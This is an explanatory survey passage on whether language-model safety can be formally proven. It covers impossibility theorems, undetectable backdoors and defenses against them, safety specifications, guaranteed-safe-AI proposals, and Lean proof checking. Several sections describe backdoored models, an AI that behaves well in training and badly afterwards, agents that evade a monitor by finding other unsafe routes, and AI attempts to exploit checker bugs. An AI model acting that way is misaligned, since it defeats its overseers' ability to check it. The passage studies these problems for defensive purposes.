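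On small image networks, fewer than half of the circuits found by sampling passed this test. Only 46.5% stayed close to the full network throughout the region for a standard set of small pictures, and only 9.5% did for images from a taxiing aircraft. When the program kept only changes that the verifier had approved, every circuit passed. For the aircraft images, the approved circuits had 6.8 parts on average, compared with 5.8 for the sampled ones. The sampled circuits were thus nearly complete, but testing them on sample inputs did not reveal what was missing. Finding an approved circuit took three minutes instead of a hundredth of a second for the aircraft images, and about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second for the small pictures. Like all such methods, this one works only on networks that verifiers can handle.

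Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the automated search for the right explanation are infeasible in the worst case, even if an approximate answer will do. A toy example from Hadad and colleagues helps show why. A network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except b.

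A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck with the first three parts, which compute b, a and a. Removing any one of them changes the answer, but removing both copies of a does not, so the first part alone is the smallest circuit. But a and a⊕b together also give b, and both are needed, so the network has two correct explanations with no parts in common. A program can try all 64 combinations of six parts, but it can't try every combination of a million.

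Like the NP-completeness of verification, this does not show that any particular network is impossible to explain, and some weaker versions of the search are fast. A proof can also use any circuit small enough to check, even if it is not the smallest. Finding one may take a long time, but after that everyone else only has to check the proof. It is harder to limit the effect of everything outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues get that limit from a verifier, whose bounds become loose in large transformers. Gross and colleagues could get it with little computation only by giving up much of the accuracy, even in a network with 8,300 weights.

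## Do any theorems show that guarantees are impossible?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, but later methods may succeed. Only a theorem could show that no method ever will. Several papers present such theorems. If a theorem shows only that guarantees fail for some model, they may still be possible for others. For example, the NP-completeness of verification implies only that some networks are hard to verify.

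### Undecidable questions about programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this to safety, showing that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Given any program T, we could write a second program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if T stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

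The theorem means that every checker misjudges some program, but the program can differ from one checker to another. No single program fools every checker, because a checker that calls everything harmful is right about all the harmful programs, and one that calls everything harmless is right about the rest.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects on these grounds. Engineers want to verify particular programs, and they have done so even for an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

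Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program. They argue that it cannot help with a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. CSER answered that designers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

The original paper's definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because the control system must allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A system that ran only programs proven safe would never run a harmful one, but it would fail this definition because it would block some harmless programs.

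A language model on its own is much simpler than an arbitrary program. It accepts text only up to a fixed length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and it computes each new token with a limited amount of arithmetic. A computer could therefore, in principle, work out the model's behaviour on every prompt. If a program can recognise a bad answer, the question of whether the model ever gives one is decidable. There are far too many prompts to check one by one in practice, but a cleverer proof might not need to. Undecidability matters again if the model can write programs and run them without limits on time or memory, though developers can impose such limits.

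### Training on unverified text

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) makes a statistical argument about training. English Wikipedia has about 4 × 10⁹ words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10¹³. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Developers who want the most accurate model therefore use text that nobody has checked, some private and some from fake accounts.

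At each step, training averages the adjustments that would best fit different people's text. This resembles estimating an average when some contributors lie. If 1% of contributors are fake and each reports a value two standard deviations above the true average, the estimate moves by about 0.02 standard deviations. Nobody can safely discard the fake values, because some honest contributors report similar ones. The shift would be small if honest people nearly agreed, but people write very differently. El-Mhamdi and colleagues survey proofs that any estimation method with strong privacy or strong resistance to fake data must lose accuracy. The loss grows with the disagreement among contributors and with the number of quantities to estimate, which for a language model are its billions of weights.

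Those proofs cover every estimation method, but the step from averages to language models has not been proved. The paper argues that secure training is very unlikely to be easier than secure averaging. Even if that is right, it implies only a trade-off between accuracy and security for models trained on unverified text. Developers could verify more of their sources or accept a less accurate model. The argument also doesn't rule out proofs about a network once its weights are fixed.

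### Errors that follow from good prediction

A theorem about false statements covers far more models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. It proves that these models will make some errors even if their training text contains none.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier that judges whether an answer is valid. Half of the test answers come from the same source as the training text and are valid, and the other half are random errors. If every question has at least E possible wrong answers, the classifier accepts an answer when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With at most V valid answers to each question, every base model satisfies

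error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how well calibrated the model is. The model gives some answers a probability above 1/E, and δ is the difference between how often those answers together appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text.

Birthdays show how the inequality works. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions about people's birthdays with the correct date and the rest with "I don't know". Each question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The table compares two models on questions about people whose birthdays neither model has seen.

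| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower limit on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a random date 90% of the time, otherwise "I don't know" | 45% | 0 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 45% | 90% | None | 0 |

Neither model gives any single date a probability above 1/364, so both classifiers reject every date, including the correct ones, which make up 45% of the test. The guessing model imitates the training text well, and the theorem nearly determines its error rate. The other model always answers "I don't know", an answer that appears only 10% of the time in the training text. This difference makes δ so large that the theorem sets no limit on that model's error rate.

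Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of 100 million training examples are facts that appear only once, the model's error rate on birthdays is at least about 18% minus δ, with a probability of at least 99%.

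Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". Later training can make a model say "I don't know" more often. In the extreme case, a program with a small database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and decline all others. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist largely because of how people grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing was always the better strategy on those nine.

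They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

The theorem therefore allows a guarantee that a model will always either answer correctly or say it doesn't know. This holds even for questions that no computer can feasibly answer, such as what a well-encrypted message contains. But a model could meet the guarantee by answering almost no questions, so a useful guarantee would also need to limit how often the model may abstain.

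### Hidden behaviour and weak filters

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that no efficient test will detect. For testers who can see the weights, the result covers only particular training methods. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in a restricted class of networks, which does not include language models, even a tester with the weights and unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect such behaviour. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter much weaker than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

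All of these theorems show that troublesome models exist, so they rule out a general test that works on every model. An efficient verifier that never certifies a faulty network cannot distinguish a classifier with undetectable hidden behaviour from an honest one trained by the same method, so it must reject nearly all the honest ones too. A customer may then be unable to get a certificate for a good network. One way around this is to check how the developer trained the network as well as examining the result.

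None of this shows that ordinary training produces undetectable faults. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They also assume that the filter has less computing power than the model, since an equally powerful filter would need its own safeguards. They conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model and has to involve its architecture and weights. This conclusion is broader than their theorem, because a filter may work well for a particular model. But a guarantee for every model does require examining the model's internals.

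### Catching a fault when it acts

A defender who cannot recognise a faulty model may still notice when an input triggers the fault. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker starts with a function that returns yes or no. A referee then draws a random input, the trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that its output on the trigger changes, while its outputs on all but a small fraction ε of inputs stay the same. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

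The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the defender might be unable to tell which of the two functions was the original.

When the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the family of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender collects a sample of the function's answers, learns a new function from them and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input.

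For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the alteration affects one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs contains no altered answers about 82% of the time. A function learned from an unaltered sample wrongly predicts the original answer to a random input at most 0.5% of the time. By repeating this with many samples and taking a majority vote, the defender can win at least about 98% of games. In general, the defence works when ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows with its number of weights, so for a model with 70 billion weights this defence would probably work only against alterations that affect an extremely small fraction of inputs.

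The defence can run quickly for any family of functions that a computer can learn quickly. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for the family of all moderately sized programs. Here too, the theorem applies to the family as a whole and does not rule out a fast defence for some of its members.

For some families of functions, a defender can do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks a series of different bits of the input. A random input follows a given path of k checks with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endings and the attacker may change the answers to at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ fraction of inputs.

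The trigger follows a path with *a* questions in the original tree and one with *b* questions in the altered tree. Every input that follows both paths also gets a changed answer, and these inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. So *a* + *b* is at least 60, and one of the paths has at least 30 questions. A random input follows such a long path in the original tree with a probability of at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree. A defender who rejects every input that needs 30 or more questions will catch nearly every trigger and reject hardly any ordinary inputs.

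This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't require learning a new function. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and would like to find them for neural networks, but they have few examples. Their eventual aim is to catch an AI that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. The trigger for that bad behaviour would not have been chosen at random, so the theorems do not apply directly. But the AI's developers would have the complete record of its training, which the defender in the game lacks.

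### Removing faults without finding them

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) defend against backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach builds on self-correction, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs that are right on most inputs but not all.

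Take a program that is supposed to multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits. It is wrong on 1% of inputs, and an adversary has chosen which ones. To find f(250), we do not ask for it directly. We draw a random number r from 0 to 999 and calculate

f(x + r) − f(r)

keeping only the last three digits throughout. If r is 613, a correct program gives f(863) = 41 and f(613) = 291. The difference is −250, and adding 1,000 gives 750. This is the right answer, because 7 × 250 = 1,750.

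The method works because f is linear, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Whatever x the adversary picks, r is equally likely to be any number, and so is x + r. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong 1% of the time, and the chance that either is wrong is at most 2%. We repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. With 11 pairs, the chance that most of them contain a wrong answer is below 3 in 100 million. With 35 pairs, it is below the 2⁻⁶⁸ of the cipher example.

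These figures do not depend on the range of inputs, so they would be the same for hundred-digit numbers. Ordinary testing can establish the other requirement, that the program is wrong on no more than 1% of inputs. If the true error rate were higher, the chance of about 4,700 correct answers in a row on random inputs would also be below 2⁻⁶⁸. This gives a guarantee as strong as a cipher's for a program that may be opaque and malicious. The guarantee assumes that the correct function is linear, but it assumes nothing about how the program works.

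Many machine learning tasks use real-number inputs from a limited region, and x + r may fall outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. They extend the line through the two answers to estimate the value at x, then take the median of many of these estimates. When the input has n numbers, the two points tend to be much closer to each other than to x, so small errors in the answers grow by a factor roughly proportional to n. The method needs no trusted data, and the number of questions does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples.

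A similar method works for polynomials, but it can multiply errors by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ for n inputs and degree d, or some 700 million for 100 inputs and degree 3. A large factor is hard to avoid. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the function 1 − |x|² is below 0.1 in more than 99% of the volume, yet it equals 1 at the centre. If the correct function is either this one or zero, a program that always answers 0 is within 0.1 of the correct value in more than 99% of the ball. Nobody can tell from its answers whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

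Goldwasser and colleagues can replace a suspect model entirely for some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, including those a shallow decision tree can solve. They use the suspect model to find the few patterns that matter, then remeasure the strength of each pattern on trusted data. The new model barely depends on which accurate model the developer supplied, so a dishonest developer gains almost nothing by choosing a particular one.

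These methods all need a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. If a coin toss decided the answer to each input, the other answers would reveal nothing about the correct answer to x. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in such a case, cleaning a suspect model takes about as much data as learning the task again.

Nobody knows a relationship of this kind for open-ended text. For example, no known formula gives the answer to "Can a six-month-old eat honey?" from the answers to randomly drawn questions. We could reword the question many times and take a majority vote, but a model that is wrong about honey may be wrong in every wording. Self-correction avoids this problem by asking about inputs that are each, on their own, unrelated to x. Some questions that language models get do have a suitable structure, such as multiplying large numbers, but a calculator already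 answers those reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other common tasks have a structure that would work, and whether access to a model's weights would help.

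## Can safe behaviour be defined precisely enough to prove?

To prove that a language model is safe, a verifier needs a specification, an exact statement of what the model must or must not do. Nobody has written one for safe behaviour in general. Researchers would still need one even if they understood every weight in the model and had a fast, exact verifier. On this view, the main obstacle is the vagueness of the goal, rather than the model's randomness, size or opacity.

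In the encryption game, the referee tosses a coin to choose which of two messages to encrypt, and the adversary wins by guessing which one it was. The referee can tell who won just by comparing the guess with the coin toss. Whether a model helps someone do harm also depends on what that person does with its answer. If a user asks which cleaning products should never be mixed, the answer could help them avoid making a poisonous gas or help them make one. The prompt and answer are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the prompt and answer cannot allow one and forbid the other.

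*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so an exact definition would have to describe the world in great detail. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

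### Exact substitutes for a vague goal

A developer can always replace a vague safety goal with an exact one, but proving that the exact goal is met may not establish what the developer wanted. Suppose a company lists 500 words connected with explosives, and a short program blocks any answer that contains one of them. The guarantee that no listed word gets through is in one respect stronger than a cipher's, because it holds for every prompt, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, with zero probability of failure. But the model can still explain how to build a bomb in another language or in words that are not on the list, and the program will also block a harmless history of mining.

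A less crude specification uses a learned judge. A second network, trained on human ratings, scores every answer for harmfulness, and no answer may score above 0.5. This specification is also exact, because the judge's weights determine every score. But suppose the judge wrongly scores 1% of harmful answers at 0.5 or below. If an attacker gets the model to write 1,000 different harmful answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one meets the specification and reaches the attacker is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

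Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable when people make it a target. A judge may agree with people about ordinary answers but still fail badly when an attacker, or the model's training, searches for answers that score well. They conclude that a specification for a capable system may need to be highly accurate.

Rules about single actions can fail in a similar way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In one of these studies, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This result may not hold elsewhere.

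Even people who know exactly what they want can write it down wrongly. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return numbers in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification tools are good at comparing a program with its specification but help little in judging whether the specification matches what the programmer intended. Language models have often made such mistakes when translating ordinary language into formal language. On one benchmark of planning problems that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34% of the translations kept the original meaning.

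### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

Whether an AI is safe depends on how it affects the world, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose including a model of the world in the proof. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification or is sufficiently unlikely to violate it. This doesn't require understanding the AI's inner workings, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

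Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, gave a sample specification. In simplified form it is

Pr[someone is harmed if the AI acts but would not be if it did nothing] < 1/10,000

Suppose an AI controls a power grid. The world model gives a 5 in 10,000 chance that a power cut injures someone whether or not the AI acts, and a 0.6 in 10,000 chance that someone is injured only because it acts. The AI passes because only the second risk counts. It gets no credit for injuries it prevents. The formula is short, but somebody still has to define "harmed" and build the model of the grid.

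The world model does not have to make exact predictions. It can state that tomorrow's demand for electricity will lie between two limits, and the verifier must then prove that the AI is safe for every value between them. But the guarantee fails if demand goes outside the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a proof of safety in the model supports a probability of safety in the real world of at least

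(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the error rate is one in a million and the system takes one step a second. A day has 86,400 steps, so the proof guarantees at least about a 92% chance of a safe day. Over 30 days, this falls to 7.5%. The true chance may be much higher, because many errors in the model do no harm. But to guarantee a failure probability of 2⁻⁶⁸ for one day in this way, engineers would need an error rate of about 2⁻⁸⁴ per step, which they could not establish by observing the grid. A proof about a physical system can be as rigorous as one in cryptography, but the failure probability it guarantees will seldom be as small.

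Specifications are sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for the AI inside it. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a person, even though nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower tasks that need no complicated specification, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a machine that cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens.

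### The claim that only proof will do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. They started from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property can't be proved, some situation that the axioms allow must violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find and exploit that situation.

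A situation can be consistent with the axioms but impossible in reality. Suppose the axioms describe a lock but leave out the fact that its only key has been destroyed. The lock is safe, but nobody can prove from these axioms that a burglar will not open it with the key.

The argument works better for a fully described computer with a finite number of states. Any safety property that holds for it has a proof, even if that proof is just a list of every case. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or write down. AES, for example, has not been broken in 25 years, although nobody has proved that it is secure. Omohundro has since noted that cryptographers add their hardness assumptions to the axioms. The argument is a good reason to prove what we can, but it does not show that everything unproved will fail.

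Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. In their scheme, a customer would have to submit a proof that the sequence is safe, and a small program in tamper-resistant hardware would check every step. If any step were wrong, the machine that makes the DNA would not start. An untrustworthy AI could write the proof, because a false proof would not pass. The checker can be very simple, since one that can check proofs in nearly all of mathematics has only 300 lines of code.

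This part of the plan rests on well-understood methods, but deciding what the proof should establish is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Proving that would require axioms that connect a DNA sequence with everything it might do in a human body.

### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, criticised both proposals in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) raises similar objections at greater length. Omohundro answered these objections, as did Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

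Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verifiers. Omohundro and Ammann both agreed that verifying large models directly is impractical. Their plans instead use a gatekeeper, a program that lets a model's output through only if it comes with a valid proof. The objection is sound, but it does not apply to their plans.

Dickson's next and more serious objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its landing software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

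Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor can also check observations against the model and switch to a simpler backup system if they contradict it. She added that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers involves writing them down where others can examine them.

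This is a good answer for power grids and factories, where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and set cautious limits, but it is much weaker for conversation. One reader asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann had already conceded that her approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She and the critics therefore largely agree about the systems that most people mean by "language models".

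They disagreed more sharply about DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Ammann suggested a property between the two, which is that the machine could refuse any sequence whose proteins might let a virus enter a human cell. It would then also refuse some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to predict the course of an illness. She acknowledged that even this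 is too hard at present.

The criticism does not defeat the approved list, which is an exact specification and could stop an AI from ordering an unapproved virus. But the list guarantees less than the phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests, so the critics had reason to read the 2023 paper as they did. The proof does not cover the board's judgement, and scientists who want a new sequence have to wait for approval. Ammann's version would let them order many new sequences without waiting, but it does not cover harm that involves no virus.

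Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. People who use a chatbot online cannot inspect its hardware. Ammann answered that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but granted that users must then trust the hardware. This makes the guarantee harder to obtain but not worthless, since a cipher also depends on the device that runs it.

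Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but not to help with the harder work of modelling the world until it was far beyond human ability. Ammann expected AI assistants to start helping experts soon, for instance by drafting models and pointing out cases that a specification had missed. AI has since advanced faster than she and her colleagues expected, but a person still has to decide whether an AI's draft matches what people meant.

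### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In 2024, Dalrymple set out to challenge the claim that real-world safety cannot be defined mathematically. Experts would use AI to help build models of systems such as power grids and epidemics. One organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning the approach needed. Other teams would then show that an AI with a proof of safety could run a valuable system such as an electricity grid or a supply chain. Dalrymple hoped success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

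In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the award was meant to fund, and that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

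ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that companies might hold back high-risk models, but rapid progress had proved this wrong. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

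*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis for the programme in May 2026, gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million would go to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It chose to start with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and an earlier American programme had shown that verified software, even on a helicopter, can withstand determined attackers.

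Neither reason was a failed attempt to specify real-world safety. Some projects on physical systems continued, including one on the supply of medicines, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. But the programme has moved towards software, where specifications are easiest to write, so it has not yet refuted the claim that Dalrymple set out to challenge. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

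### Which properties could be defined next?

Cryptographers did not start with good definitions either. Attacks like the one on CBC forced them to strengthen the 1982 definition of security, which had left out an ability that attackers have. They could repair the definition because they could describe that ability exactly, as a set of messages and replies. Researchers can describe some properties of language models in the same way.

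Suppose an assistant can read its owner's diary and arranges meetings with strangers. It should reveal only when the owner is free. We can turn this into a game. The adversary writes two diaries with the same free hours, one with a dentist's appointment at three o'clock and the other with a job interview. The referee tosses a coin to decide which diary to give the assistant. The adversary then talks to the assistant for as long as they like and guesses which diary it has. The diaries must have the same free hours because the assistant is allowed to reveal those, just as the messages in the encryption game must have the same length because encryption is allowed to reveal length.

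This definition contains no vague words. A model that reads the whole diary might well fail to meet it, since a clever stranger may talk the model into revealing the appointment. But if a simple program passes only the free hours to the model, the model receives the same input in both cases, so the adversary's advantage is exactly zero, and proving this doesn't require understanding the weights.

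Developers can define part of accuracy precisely. For example, they can require every quotation in an answer to appear word for word in the document it names. A short program can check this, but not whether the quotation supports the claim it is cited for.

Safety is harder to define when the danger lies in what a model knows. A natural definition is that a model is harmless if nobody can do anything dangerous with it that they could not do about as well without it. Cryptographers use similar comparisons to define when a message reveals nothing, but they allow the adversary to be any program that runs in a feasible time. Instructions for a bomb are a fixed text, so some such program already contains them and can produce them without a model. If the definition of harmlessness allowed the same adversaries, even a model that hands out the instructions would count as harmless.

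A cipher avoids the problem because the referee draws its key at random, so no program can contain the key in advance. The diary game avoids it in the same way, with a coin toss. A definition of dangerous knowledge would have to state what real people do not know and how hard it would be for them to find out without the model. Both differ from person to person and change whenever somebody publishes something new.

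## Can the guarantee cover the system around the model instead?

In the diary example, the owner's appointments stayed secret because a simple program never gave them to the model, so nobody had to prove anything about the weights. A simple program can also check a model's output before anyone relies on it.

If a stranger tells us that 8,051 is 83 times 97, we can check by multiplying, without knowing how the stranger found the numbers or whether the stranger is honest. Evidence like this is called a certificate, and a simple program can check it no matter who or what produced it. The guarantee then depends only on the parts of the system that must be correct for it to hold, called the trusted base, and the model does not have to be one of them. The verification researcher Donaldson (2026) calls language models and proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven" for this reason.

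A proof checker can reject everything that arrives without a valid proof, though it will then also reject many true statements. The theorem that weak filters cannot reliably recognise harmful prompts does not rule this out, because it applies to filters that must judge a text on its own, without an accompanying proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

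They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a formal language for mathematics and programming. Lean turns every proof into a long expression, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Writing such proofs used to be very slow. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

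The volunteers needed to know that the kernel accepted the proof, and also that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. It states that the zeta function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. The seventeen million lines could have redefined a symbol, so the volunteers put this statement in a separate file that used nothing but Mathlib. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement.

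Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. They exported it as plain data, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere, and ran several checkers on it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results as they came in. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out adding the conclusion as a new axiom. One checker accepted the proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

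### What the proof still depends on

The trusted base consists of the definition of the hypothesis, the rules of Lean's logic, the checkers, and the compilers and computers that run them. It does not include Claude or Alpöge. If everything in the base is sound, a false proof has no chance of passing, even if the adversary who wrote it had unlimited computing power. As in cryptography, the guarantee depends partly on an unproved assumption, in this case that set theory does not contradict itself. Mathematicians have found no reason to doubt this in more than a century of work.

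The checkers have been less reliable than the logic they implement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained that the kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of a different bug that its developers had already fixed.

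*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the proof-software blog Machine Logic, sceptically compared a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that won't start when the first one breaks down. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. An AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

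Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, under close human supervision. It also wrote a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent if set theory is, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A compiler bug could still make con-leche go wrong, so there is a second version, written in the programming language Rust and proved to follow the same algorithm. A false proof would have to get past both versions. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

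Some people worry that an AI will look for a bug in the checker instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner, who supervised con-leche, had seen AI agents try this only when explicitly asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Nobody can calculate the chance that a bug remains in the checker the way we can calculate the chance of guessing a key. But a checker is a small public program that stays the same whichever model writes the proof, so people can study it for years, as they have studied AES.

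### Proving the wrong theorem

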